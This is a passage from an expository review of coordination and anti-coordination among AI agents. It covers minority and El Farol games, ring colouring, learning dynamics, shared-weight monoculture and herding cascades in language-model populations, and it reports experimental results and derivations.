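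Penna and Viennot prove that agents settle reasonably fast if p is a little below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If p doesn't shrink as the number of neighbours grows, settling can take exponentially long, even in a simple coordination game. They also describe a faster method, in which agents announce that they want to switch, and each then switches with a probability that falls as more of its neighbours make the same announcement. AI agents with a message channel could easily do this.

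### Agents that learned to wait

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find such a cure for themselves. Copies of one model were placed on rings of 3, 5 or 11 agents, and each was asked to choose one of two colours so that no neighbours matched. Because each ring had an odd number of agents, the best possible outcome was one conflict, meaning one pair of matching neighbours. All the agents chose at the same time, for 15 steps. Each saw its own and its neighbours' past colours, along with a private note that it could rewrite at every step.

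The score below measures how close the number of conflicts was to the minimum, averaged over the whole run. A score of 100% means one conflict throughout, and 0% means no improvement on the starting number.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Rule: revise with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
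| Rule: choose a colour at random | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-4.1 Nano did far worse than choosing at random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also stayed stuck in loops. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, broke out of them, but the simple rule with inertia still beat it on every ring. (Once o3 agents had reached one conflict, they almost never made things worse, while the rule sometimes did.)

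The o3 agents began by choosing whichever colour their neighbours weren't using. After seeing everyone flip back and forth, some wrote in their notes that an agent in conflict should "wait one turn before switching to see if neighbors resolve it". In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept flipping, and one step later a single conflict remained.

The copies also had to wait on different turns, since waiting doesn't help if they all then switch together. They ran at a temperature of 1, which adds some randomness, and small differences in their histories would then have grown. The prompt also gave each agent a number. In a small preliminary test on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 agents used these numbers, writing that the agent with the smallest number should switch while the others stay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached one conflict,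 though Gemini didn't reliably stay there. In another small test, Parsaee and colleagues gave o3's final notes to o3-mini agents, which then broke the loop in two of three runs.

People seem to keep their choices unchanged more readily than language models do. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied groups of 2 to 17 players who each pick a number, without communicating, to make the sum match a hidden target. Simultaneous revision causes trouble similar to that in anti-coordination games, though this isn't one. If three players learn that their sum is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60.

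For each unit of error, groups of people corrected by 0.77 units on average and groups of language models by 1.39. In the largest groups, when the feedback included the size of the error, 19% of the people kept the same number for a whole game and left the correcting to others, but no language model ever did. The models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old by now, and training can change this behavior. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason for doing so, it kept its number more often.

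### The El Farol problem and the minority game

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar in Santa Fe, El Farol, that is pleasant only when fewer than, say, 60% of the regulars come. Each regular decides independently whether to go and knows only the past attendance. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that nobody can reason their way to the right answer, because a prediction that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. If most people predict low attendance, they go and the bar is full, and if most predict high attendance, they stay at home and it is empty.

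Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced this problem to the minority game, where the smaller of two sides wins. With 11 players, any split of six to five is an equilibrium, whichever players are among the six, because a loser who switches alone joins what becomes the larger side and still loses.

Suppose seven players choose A and four choose B, so B wins as the minority side. If everyone responds by choosing the side that just won, all 11 choose B, then all 11 choose A, and so on forever. The players do better if their choices also depend on whether they won, since that differs between them. If the four winners stay and each of the seven losers switches with probability 1/7, the next split has a 59% chance of being six to five, the most even split possible.

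Players in the classical models start with more variety than copies of one model do, because each player has its own small set of strategies for turning past outcomes into a choice. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics*, find that this variety is critical for steady attendance at the bar. Even so, *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes a regime in which past outcomes contain no information that the players' strategies can use to predict the next winning side.

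### The share at which a stronger model loses its advantage

Chong and colleagues study the minority game when some agents run on a stronger model than the rest. Let the stronger agents make up a share f of the population. After any given run of past results, the weaker agents lean towards one side, say A, and each chooses it with probability 1/2 + e, where e measures how predictable they are. Each stronger agent recognises the lean and chooses B with probability q.

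Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A weaker agent's choice is then worth (1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e on average, and a stronger agent's is worth (1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1). The average over the whole population is

2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, most agents choose A, so B wins and the stronger agents are right. When it is negative, the stronger agents have themselves made B the crowded side. In a large population, the change comes where the expression equals zero, at

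f* = 2e/(2e + 2q − 1)

For example, f* is 25% when e = 0.1 and q = 0.8. A more reliable model has a higher q and therefore a lower f*, so its users run into each other sooner.

Above f*, the outcome depends on whether the copies respond to one another. If they herd, each following the same rule as before, their advantage of 2q − 1 + 2e over the weaker agents becomes an equally large disadvantage. If they share out the winning side among themselves, they can gain at most what the weaker agents lose, which is 2e per weaker agent, or 2e(1 − f)/f per copy. Their lead over the weaker agents is then at most 2e/f.

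The researchers tested this with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Each agent saw the winning sides and its own record from the last three rounds. The agents played 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50. From populations with at most one stronger agent, the researchers estimated e = 0.039 and q = 0.737, which puts f* at 14%.

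| Stronger agents | Share | Measured advantage | Prediction if copies herd | Prediction if copies share | Correlation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | |
| 2 | 18% | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 55% | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | 0.25 |

The results were close to the herding predictions. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, and six stronger agents did clearly worse than the five weaker ones. The stronger agents' choices had a correlation close to the 0.22 that herding implies, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated.

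The effect of a correlation of 0.2 grows with the population. If N agents choose each side equally often overall and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the gap between the two sides is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what independent coin flips would give. When all 11 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, ρ was 0.16 and the variance was 2.59 times the coin-flip value. Each agent lost 0.40 per round, compared with 0.25 for 11 coin-flippers. If 1,000 agents had the same correlation, the typical gap between the sides would be about 400 agents, compared with about 32 for independent coin flips.

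It's less clear that the stronger model was responding to the crowd at all. It chose against the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, where the theory implies 60% and ignoring the crowd would give 50%. Chong and colleagues also calculate what happens if the copies share a rule that has nothing to do with the crowd. With six agents, the predicted loss is nearly the same, −0.28, because a group that makes up more than half the population is on the crowded side whichever side it chooses. So a shared rule is enough to produce the reversal, even if the rule ignores the crowd.

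The researchers then tried to separate the copies by giving every agent a private random number in each round. This lowered the correlation from 0.24 to 0.01 with two stronger agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed it with three. The advantage didn't return, and was −0.04, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.24 with one, two, three and six stronger agents.

One reason is that the agents mostly ignored the number. If they had used it as a coin, choosing A whenever it was below one half, their choices would have matched that rule every time. The stronger agents' choices matched it 58% of the time, and chance alone gives 50%. The other reason is that the right amount of randomness depends on f. To stay ahead in the theory, stronger agents must replace their choice with a coin flip at a rate above

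1 − 2e(1 − f)/((2q − 1)f)

With six of the 11 agents and the estimated values of e and q, that is 86% of rounds, so the operator is paying for a strong model but mostly relying on a coin flip.

This is a small pilot with one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per setting. The lone agent's advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be zero. The predicted f* has a 95% range from 7% to 25%, which makes its agreement with the measured 13% less impressive. The reversal at six is the best-supported result, but it comes from two runs, with advantages of −0.25 and −0.41.

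### Language models at the bar

Three studies of the El Farol problem give rather different results. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. An agent won by requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or by holding back when there wasn't. With four agents and two units, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53.8%. Four agents choosing by coin flip would overload it in only 31%.

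Mori and Johnson blame the overload on similar reasoning, which makes the agents request at the same time. But the larger models must also have requested too often, because if an average of two agents request per round, overload can happen in at most two thirds of rounds, however correlated their requests are.

The incentives encouraged agents to request more than half the time. Against three coin-flippers, an agent wins 50% of the time by requesting and only 12.5% of the time by holding back, so flipping a coin isn't a best response. In the equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests 65% of the time and overload happens in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this equilibrium. Coin-flipping is therefore a sensible target for an operator who wants to prevent overload, but selfish agents with these payoffs would move away from it.

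The comparison between larger and smaller models is also shaky because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts. With three agents and one unit, larger models overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious and in 89% when told to be optimistic.

Attendance was much steadier in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Twenty copies of GPT-4o moved around a grid with a bar in the middle, sent messages to nearby agents and kept short memories. The bar became uncomfortable with 12 or more inside. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above that level instead of swinging between full and empty. The copies also came to behave differently from one another. Those that had been inside longest tended to stay when it got crowded, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make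 room for others.

The grid probably helped keep the agents from all switching together, even though they acted at the same time. They started in different places and could move only one square per step, so they couldn't all enter or leave at once, which works like inertia. They also had no payoffs to maximise, and many seem to have stayed for the company, which may be why the bar remained a little too full.

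In the third study, agents earned less when they had more information about each other's choices. For *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B play for 20 rounds. Going to the bar paid 10 if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, and staying home paid 1. Every agent learned the previous attendance, and the researchers varied how many of the others' individual choices it could also see. The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 when agents saw none of these choices and 125 when they saw them all.

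Both totals are poor. Under the same scoring, a group that always stayed at home would get 128, ten agents who each flipped a coin would average about 510, and the best possible total is 821.

The agents tended to move away from what the agents they observed had just done, which is the behavior that anti-coordination rewards. But when many agents avoid the same crowd at the same moment, they form a new crowd somewhere else. The arrangement of the observation links also mattered. With the number of links fixed at 40, two tightly linked groups with few links between them got 110, while a network with hubs got 163.

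### Does seeing past outcomes let copies spread out?

A past outcome that every copy sees can't alone lead them to choose differently, which is why the players who all chose the last winning side never spread out. Copies need something that differs between them, such as their own past choices, their position or a number in the prompt, and a reason for some to keep their current choice while others switch.

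The agents in the minority game had one such difference, since each saw its own record, but they seem to have made little use of it. The correlation among 11 copies of the stronger model was somewhat lower than herding would produce, yet they still did worse than if they had chosen at random. In LoopBench, o3 agents used their records to spread out. Their task was easier in one respect, because they all had the same goal and lost nothing by waiting. In the minority game, at least six of 11 agents lose every round, and a loser that keeps the same choice may keep losing.

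Results are also mixed on whether more capable models do better. They clearly did in LoopBench, but they did worse in the minority game and perhaps in Mori and Johnson's experiment. The difference may be due to what the agents could see. A capable model that knows which neighbour did what can work out who should move, while one that sees only the winning side can do little except follow a pattern that its copies also follow. Ilami and Heydari found that seeing individual choices hurt performance, which seems to contradict this. But they tested a single small model from 2024, and the small models in LoopBench couldn't use such information either.

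Without waiting for better models, an operator can have the software that runs the agents stagger their turns or make each agent skip most rounds at random. The software enforces the skipped turns, whereas agents can ignore a random number in a prompt. If agents that skip turns can see how even the split is, they can also reach an even split and stay there, while agents that choose by coin flip keep missing it by chance.

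## What changes when agents are trained against each other or look ahead?

In the dynamics described so far, agents switch from one action to another. Training instead changes an agent's policy gradually, raising the probability of actions that have yielded high payoffs, so agents that train together adjust to each other's probabilities.

### Two learners with the same start

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they match. The first chooses action A with probability p and the second with probability q. On average, A pays the first agent 1 − q and B pays it q, so the advantage of A is 1 − 2q. In the replicator equation, a standard model of gradual learning, each agent's probability moves in the direction of this advantage:

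dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

The equation describes how multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm, behaves when its steps are very small (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*). The algorithm gives each action a weight and raises that weight faster for actions with higher payoffs.

If the agents start with the same probability, their probabilities stay equal. Both follow dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive below 1/2 and negative above it, so they converge to p = q = 1/2, where each earns 1/2.

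A small initial difference between p and q changes the outcome, and the agents end up on different actions, each earning 1. Let p = 1/2 + x and q = 1/2 + y, with x and y small. Then dx/dt is about −y/2 and dy/dt is about −x/2. Adding these equations shows that x + y shrinks as e^(−t/2), and subtracting them shows that x − y grows as e^(t/2).

The table shows how long this takes if p and q start equally far above and below 1/2.

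| Starting difference between p and q | Time until each agent chooses its own action 99% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.4 |
| 0.0001 | 21.6 |
| 0.000001 | 30.8 |
| 0 | Never |

Agents that start far from 1/2 may get closer to it before they separate. Suppose the first agent chooses A with probability p = 90% and the second with probability q = 89%. Both probabilities fall at first, because each agent moves away from A when the other chooses it so often. When q reaches 50%, p is 64%. (The ratio of p(1 − p) to q(1 − q) stays constant, because both quantities grow at the relative rate (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q).) From then on, A gives the first agent a higher payoff than the alternative, so p rises again while q keeps falling.

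For coordinating agents the signs are reversed. The difference between them shrinks and any shared leaning grows, so an identical start does no harm.

Agents with their own weights rarely learn in exactly the same way. In practice, they estimate the advantage of an action by trying it, and two agents that draw their actions independently will soon have different experiences. These differences eventually separate them unless something keeps pulling them back to choosing each action with probability 1/2. A training bonus for randomness can do this. If the bonus is τ times the entropy of the agent's choice (a measure of its randomness), a small difference between the agents grows at the rate 1/2 − τ, so it dies out when τ is above 1/2.

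### One set of weights in every seat

Operators often use one set of weights for every agent. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) shows that, on average, each training update then improves the reward of one randomly chosen agent while the others keep the current policy. In the two-agent game, this again pushes p towards 1/2. But now there is no separate q, and random differences in experience can't make the agents' policies diverge because all of that experience updates the same weights.

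The loss can be much larger with more agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers n agents that earn 1 only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. A shared policy that chooses one action with probability θ earns 2θ^(n/2)(1 − θ)^(n/2) on average, which is at most 2/2^n, or 50% for two agents and 0.2% for ten. This game is unusually strict, but if any even split counted, ten copies choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time.

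In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared agents that each had their own neural network with agents that shared one, using one game that rewards distinct actions and another that rewards identical ones. Agents played for ten steps at a time and could see everyone's previous actions. The table shows their average reward after training.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared network with agent labels |
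|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct actions rewarded | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions rewarded | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Agents that shared weights matched trivially but could not specialise, even when they could see past actions, because every agent saw the same record. Agents with separate networks, by contrast, hardly ever matched in the larger groups.

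The last column is more surprising, because a network that receives a label for each agent could in principle learn a different role for each, yet it specialised only slightly. Tessera and colleagues trace this to conflicting updates. Two agents see nearly the same thing but need to act differently, so a change that helps one tends to undo what the other has learned. When the network received only the label and not the past actions, the conflict nearly disappeared and the agents did better. Their method uses a second network to generate a separate set of weights from each label, and produced about as much diversity as separate networks did.

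A shared signal can replace a label, but only if it distinguishes between the agents. A traffic light works because it shows green to one car and red to the other.

An operator can also lose roles that agents have already learned. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) describes a method that trains a team with separate policies, picks one member, and copies its weights to every member of a new team. This makes the team easy to resize but discards the differences between the original members, and performance can depend on which one the operator copies.

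### The cost of learning the same thing

Two papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, treat this kind of sameness as a risk in itself. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies agents that have the same parameterisation and learn by following the gradient, the direction of policy change that raises reward fastest. It proves that in symmetric anti-coordination games, agents that start identical always have the same policy as each other. They converge to the only mixed equilibrium in which all their policies match, although a small difference between them would be enough to push them away from it. The paper calls the resulting loss the Price of Monoculture, and in the two-agent game above it is half of what the agents could earn.

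Karuturi and colleagues also derive a threshold, δ*, and find that architectural diversity below it doesn't free the agents. This is consistent with the equations above, where any difference grows, because a very small difference takes a long time to matter and training may stop first. With 20 units of training time, for example, the two agents reach 99% only if they start at least 0.0002 apart. Two systems can also be built differently and still begin with almost the same policy.

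The researchers report sharp changes at the predicted thresholds and large losses for identical agents in experiments with gradient learners, firms choosing how much to produce, and language models playing Hawk–Dove. In this anti-coordination game, each player would rather be the aggressive one, but both suffer if both are aggressive. The experiments with gradient learners test the theory most directly. Language models' weights usually stay fixed during play, so if copies of one model do badly at Hawk–Dove, the cause may be how they read the game's history rather than the trap in the proof.

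*The Clone Game* describes a risk that can remain even when agents are doing as well as possible. Suppose every agent in a coordination game chooses the same action. Total payoff is at its maximum, no agent can gain by switching, and no agent has any regret, meaning that no single action would have earned it more over the whole history. But an exploit that works against that action works against every agent. The paper measures this exposure by "strategic collision" and proves that the collision rate equals the expected rate at which such an exploit transfers from one agent to another.

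Its proposed remedy extends multiplicative weights with a bonus for actions that are rare in the population and a private niche for each agent. Across six games, the average collision rate fell from 0.569 to 0.430 and the success rate of attacks from 0.613 to 0.472, while the agents kept 94% of the payoff they earned under the standard algorithm. The bonus in effect adds an anti-coordination game to the agents' existing game. That should help most where several actions pay about equally well. When agents need to match to work together, reducing collisions must also reduce their payoff.

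### Training reaches an equilibrium, but which one?

Agents overshoot when they all switch to a best response at the same moment. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that many agents can train at once without overshooting if the game has a potential function and their steps are small enough.

The result covers Markov games, in which the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the situation they face next. Each agent's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting less. In a Markov potential game, when one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's value. So if every agent follows the gradient of its own value, together they follow the gradient of the potential. If the steps are small enough, the potential rises with each one, even though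 all the agents update at once.

The agents reach a state in which none can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ε². If they have to estimate the gradient from samples of play, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

How small the steps must be depends on the number of agents. Leonardos and colleagues use a step size of

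(1 − γ)³ / (2nγA)

where n is the number of agents, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and γ the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With two actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.00014 for two agents and 0.0000028 for 100.

With larger steps, the agents can start flipping together again. Suppose n identical copies use multiplicative weights, and each earns 1 for every other agent that chooses a different action. Let a be the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 1/2. If η is the step size, each step changes a to

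a − η(n − 1) tanh(a/2)

When a is near zero, this multiplies it by 1 − η(n − 1)/2, so the copies approach an even split only if η(n − 1) is below 4. A step size of 1 is small enough for two agents, but with 101 agents it has to be below 0.04. Above the limit, the whole population alternates between favouring one action and favouring the other.

Piliouras and colleagues find similar and worse results in games where a very large population shares resources. If the learning steps are too large, learning can become chaotic, or the average delay can rise to 2^d times the minimum, where d is the power at which delay grows with load. The delay is this high when everyone crowds onto one of two identical servers. If delay grows with the square of the load, for example, each agent waits four times as long as under an even split.

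Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers games that only approximately have a potential, including ones where agents update at different times. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) simulates learning in random games with at least one strict equilibrium and finds that it is more likely to reach an equilibrium when the game is closer to having a potential.

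None of this determines which equilibrium the agents reach. The two copies stuck at p = q = 1/2 satisfy the theorem, since neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in potential games, mixed equilibria like this one are almost always saddle points, where the potential rises in some directions and falls in others. An agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the potential can curve only when two or more agents change together. If it curves down in one such direction, it must curve up in another. In the two-agent game, it falls when both agents move towards A and rises when one moves towards A and the other towards B. Ordinary noise will therefore usually push separate learners off the mixed equilibrium, but copies that share a policy can't move in opposite directions, so they can't raise the potential.

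Separate learners can still settle on a poor pure equilibrium. Suppose two agents are coordinating with r = 0.4, so that a match on A is worth 0.6 and a match on B is worth 0.4. If p and q are their probabilities of choosing A, then dp/dt = p(1 − p)(q − r). When both start with a 35% chance of choosing A, both drift to B and stay there, although a match on A is worth 50% more. Their starting point determines which option they agree on, much as it does under best response.

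Rare errors can change this in the long run, but that may take longer than any training run. Logit response favours the equilibria with the highest potential, but *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another learning rule that selects those with the highest total payoff.

### Groups that learn incompatible conventions

When agents learn a convention from scratch, chance often determines which one they learn. The particular convention may not matter within a group, but it does when members of different groups meet.

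*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives an example in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together will probably settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. But if agents from two such pairs play together, their levers match only one time in nine, so they get 0.11 on average. If both pairs had learned to pull the tenth lever, any two of the agents would get 0.9.

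Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that leads agents to choose the tenth lever. In ordinary self-play, an agent trains with a partner that has learned the same arbitrary labels. Other-play randomly swaps equivalent options, such as the nine levers, in the partner's policy. Agents can no longer reliably coordinate on one of the nine because a swap could change the partner's choice to any of them, but the tenth lever is never swapped.

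Other-play needs a list of equivalent options, which may be hard to write for a complicated task. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for changes to a policy that leave its expected reward the same. Agents trained to be compatible under these changes worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents that used only the symmetries of the environment.

Rewarding randomness during training can also prevent arbitrary conventions, but it can make agents too cautious. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) shows this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice receives a large penalty for revealing the animal. With a small bonus for randomness, the agents settle on an arbitrary meaning for the light. With a bonus large enough to prevent this, Bob often guesses wrong even after Alice has shown him the animal,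 so she prefers to leave the game early.

Some games have no option that stands out. If two agents that have not trained together must both choose left or both choose right, and nothing distinguishes the two choices, no training method can make them match more than half the time. To do better, they need an outside convention or a chance to communicate.

Separate populations of one language model may well reach the same convention, because the model's policy favours it, as Flint and colleagues found. Incompatible conventions are more likely between companies that use different models, or that train their own copies of a model further with their own agents. Each company would see complete agreement in its own tests, and the failure would appear only when agents from different companies interacted. An operator who expects such interactions should also test its agents with agents trained elsewhere.

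### Taking turns and holding out

Unlike a myopic agent, one that looks ahead can take turns with another agent, or accept a loss now to change the other's behavior.

Players can settle on one event or take turns in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which they disagree about which event is better. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version where the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7 if both go to football, and the reverse if both go to the ballet. If they go to different events, both get 0. People often solve this game by taking turns. Best response to the last round can't produce turn-taking, because after both choose football, each does best by choosing football again. But taking turns is an equilibrium of the repeated game, as *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot,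 provably* (2026) notes. An agent that chooses its own favorite on the other's turn gets 0 for that round.

In ten-round games against a program that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points but would have earned 85 by following the alternation. It could recognise the pattern, since it correctly predicted the program's next move from round 5 onwards when Akata and colleagues asked it to. In the 2023 preprint of the study, GPT-4 began alternating in round 6 when it had to make a prediction before each choice.

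GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones have done better. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had pairs of models play a repeated battle of the sexes. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, Llama 3.1 405B coordinated very little, and GPT-4o was in between. These models are from 2024, so the results don't show how well current models take turns.

Insisting on a favourite can make sense against an agent that learns. Suppose the second player follows fictitious play over the last five rounds, and both players went to the ballet in all five. The second player will choose football once it expects the first player to do so more than 10/17, or 59%, of the time. If the first player now chooses football three times in a row, three of the five rounds in memory are football, and the second player switches to football. The first player has lost 3 × 7 = 21 points and gains 3 points in every later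 round, so it comes out ahead if the game lasts more than ten rounds from its first football choice. A myopic agent would not do this, because each of the first three rounds makes it worse off.

Holding out also works against an agent that learns by gradient. If the first agent in the anti-coordination game at the start of this section stops learning and always chooses A, the second agent's probability of choosing A falls from 50% to 1% in 4.6 units of time. Two learners that start 0.01 apart take 12.4 units to separate. An operator could produce the same effect by freezing one agent while the other trains.

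But if both agents reason in the same way, both may refuse to give way. In the battle of the sexes, each then insists on its own favourite and both earn nothing. In Hawk–Dove, two copies could both stay aggressive, each waiting for the other to back down. Looking ahead gives them a reason to want different roles, but they still need a way to decide who gets which.

An agent can try to coordinate with another by making a commitment that the other can see. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents' strategies are computer programs. In one run of a coordination game, both final programs always chose the action that led to the best payoff, and one contained the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." This is only one run, in a game where the same outcome was best for both agents. Commitments would be harder to coordinate in Hawk–Dove, since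 each agent would benefit from being the first to commit to the better role.

### Alternation without foresight

Agents that alternate aren't necessarily taking turns. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four repeated games for ten rounds. One was Snowdrift, an anti-coordination game with the same order of payoffs as Hawk–Dove:

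| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

Two agents that take turns playing B earn 3 per round on average. Without messages, both agents in 583 of 600 Qwen 2.5 7B pairs switched actions every round. But 88% of those pairs switched in step, playing A together and then B together, which earns only 1.5. Granite 3.3 8B behaved similarly.

Simultaneous best response would produce exactly this pattern in Snowdrift, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same models also alternated in Harmony, where A gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Their switching seems to have had little to do with the payoffs.

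When each agent could send a one-sentence message before choosing, the share of choices that differed from the agent's previous one fell from 64% to 19%, averaged over the four models, four games and six ways of describing each game. The effect was large for Qwen and Granite but much smaller for Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, which had switched less to begin with. The agents generally moved towards both playing A. In Snowdrift that isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 by switching to B alone, but it gives them twice the payoff of switching between A and B together.

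These pairs also show that averages can mislead someone monitoring for monoculture. An agent that alternates over ten rounds plays each action half the time, which looks like diversity. Lorè and colleagues point out that the overall share of each action can stay constant even if every agent switches in every round. An operator has to compare the agents' actions round by round to tell whether they are taking turns or making the same choice as each other in every round.

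Looking ahead can also create a conflict where short-sighted agents would have none. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states. In the first, agent A gets 2 and agent B gets 0, whatever they do. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The state stays the same if the agents choose the same action and changes if they don't. An agent that cares only about its current reward has no reason to prefer either action. But agents that look ahead are playing matching pennies, because the agent receiving 2 wants to match and the other wants to differ. The game then has no equilibrium in which both agents choose their actions with certainty, even though each state on its own has a potential function.

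## Does sameness come from interaction or from shared training?

In best-response theory, agents act alike because they respond to each other. But copies of one model often give the same answer before they interact, so a population can agree even if no agent has influenced another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) treats these two sources of sameness as separate ways for a system to fail. In "monoculture collapse", agents that run on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors. Keeping agents from reading each other's work can prevent conformity bias but not monoculture collapse.

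### Separate populations of one model

One way to tell the causes apart is to run several populations on the same model with the same instructions. Suppose each agent chooses A or B, and a share p of its population chooses A. Two agents from one large population then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p varies between populations, agents agree more often within a population than across populations, and the average difference is

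2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p. Shared training may push every population towards A, but it gives no reason for one population to choose A and another B. If 90% of agents choose A everywhere, two agents agree 82% of the time whether or not they belong to the same population, and the difference is zero. If half the populations settle entirely on A and the rest on B, agents always agree within a population but only half the time across populations.

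A clear difference between populations is therefore evidence of interaction if they received the same inputs, but the lack of a difference doesn't rule interaction out. Flint and colleagues found that large populations in the naming game nearly always settled on the same word, even though the agents had to interact to settle on it.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, made this comparison for 13 models. Agents picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices. In another 16 groups, or "worlds", of 720 agents each, agents acted one at a time and saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. In eight of these worlds, the most recommended songs also came first on the list.

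Without the counts, two random halves of the population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations, but when the counts were added, worlds running on the same model ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, in the worlds with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among the isolated agents did. As in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents followed each other even though nothing rewarded them for agreeing. Worlds running on models that reason before answering differed from each other about half as much as worlds running on the other models.

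Agents that never interact can also agree because they share instructions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, with no contact between runs, on the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their statistical methods varied a good deal, but their estimates were broadly consistent, and only 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told the agent to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. With either prompt, two Claude Code runs would agree about the hypothesis 82% of the time, but the instruction to look for support reversed the conclusion that most runs reached.

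### Subtracting what agents do alone

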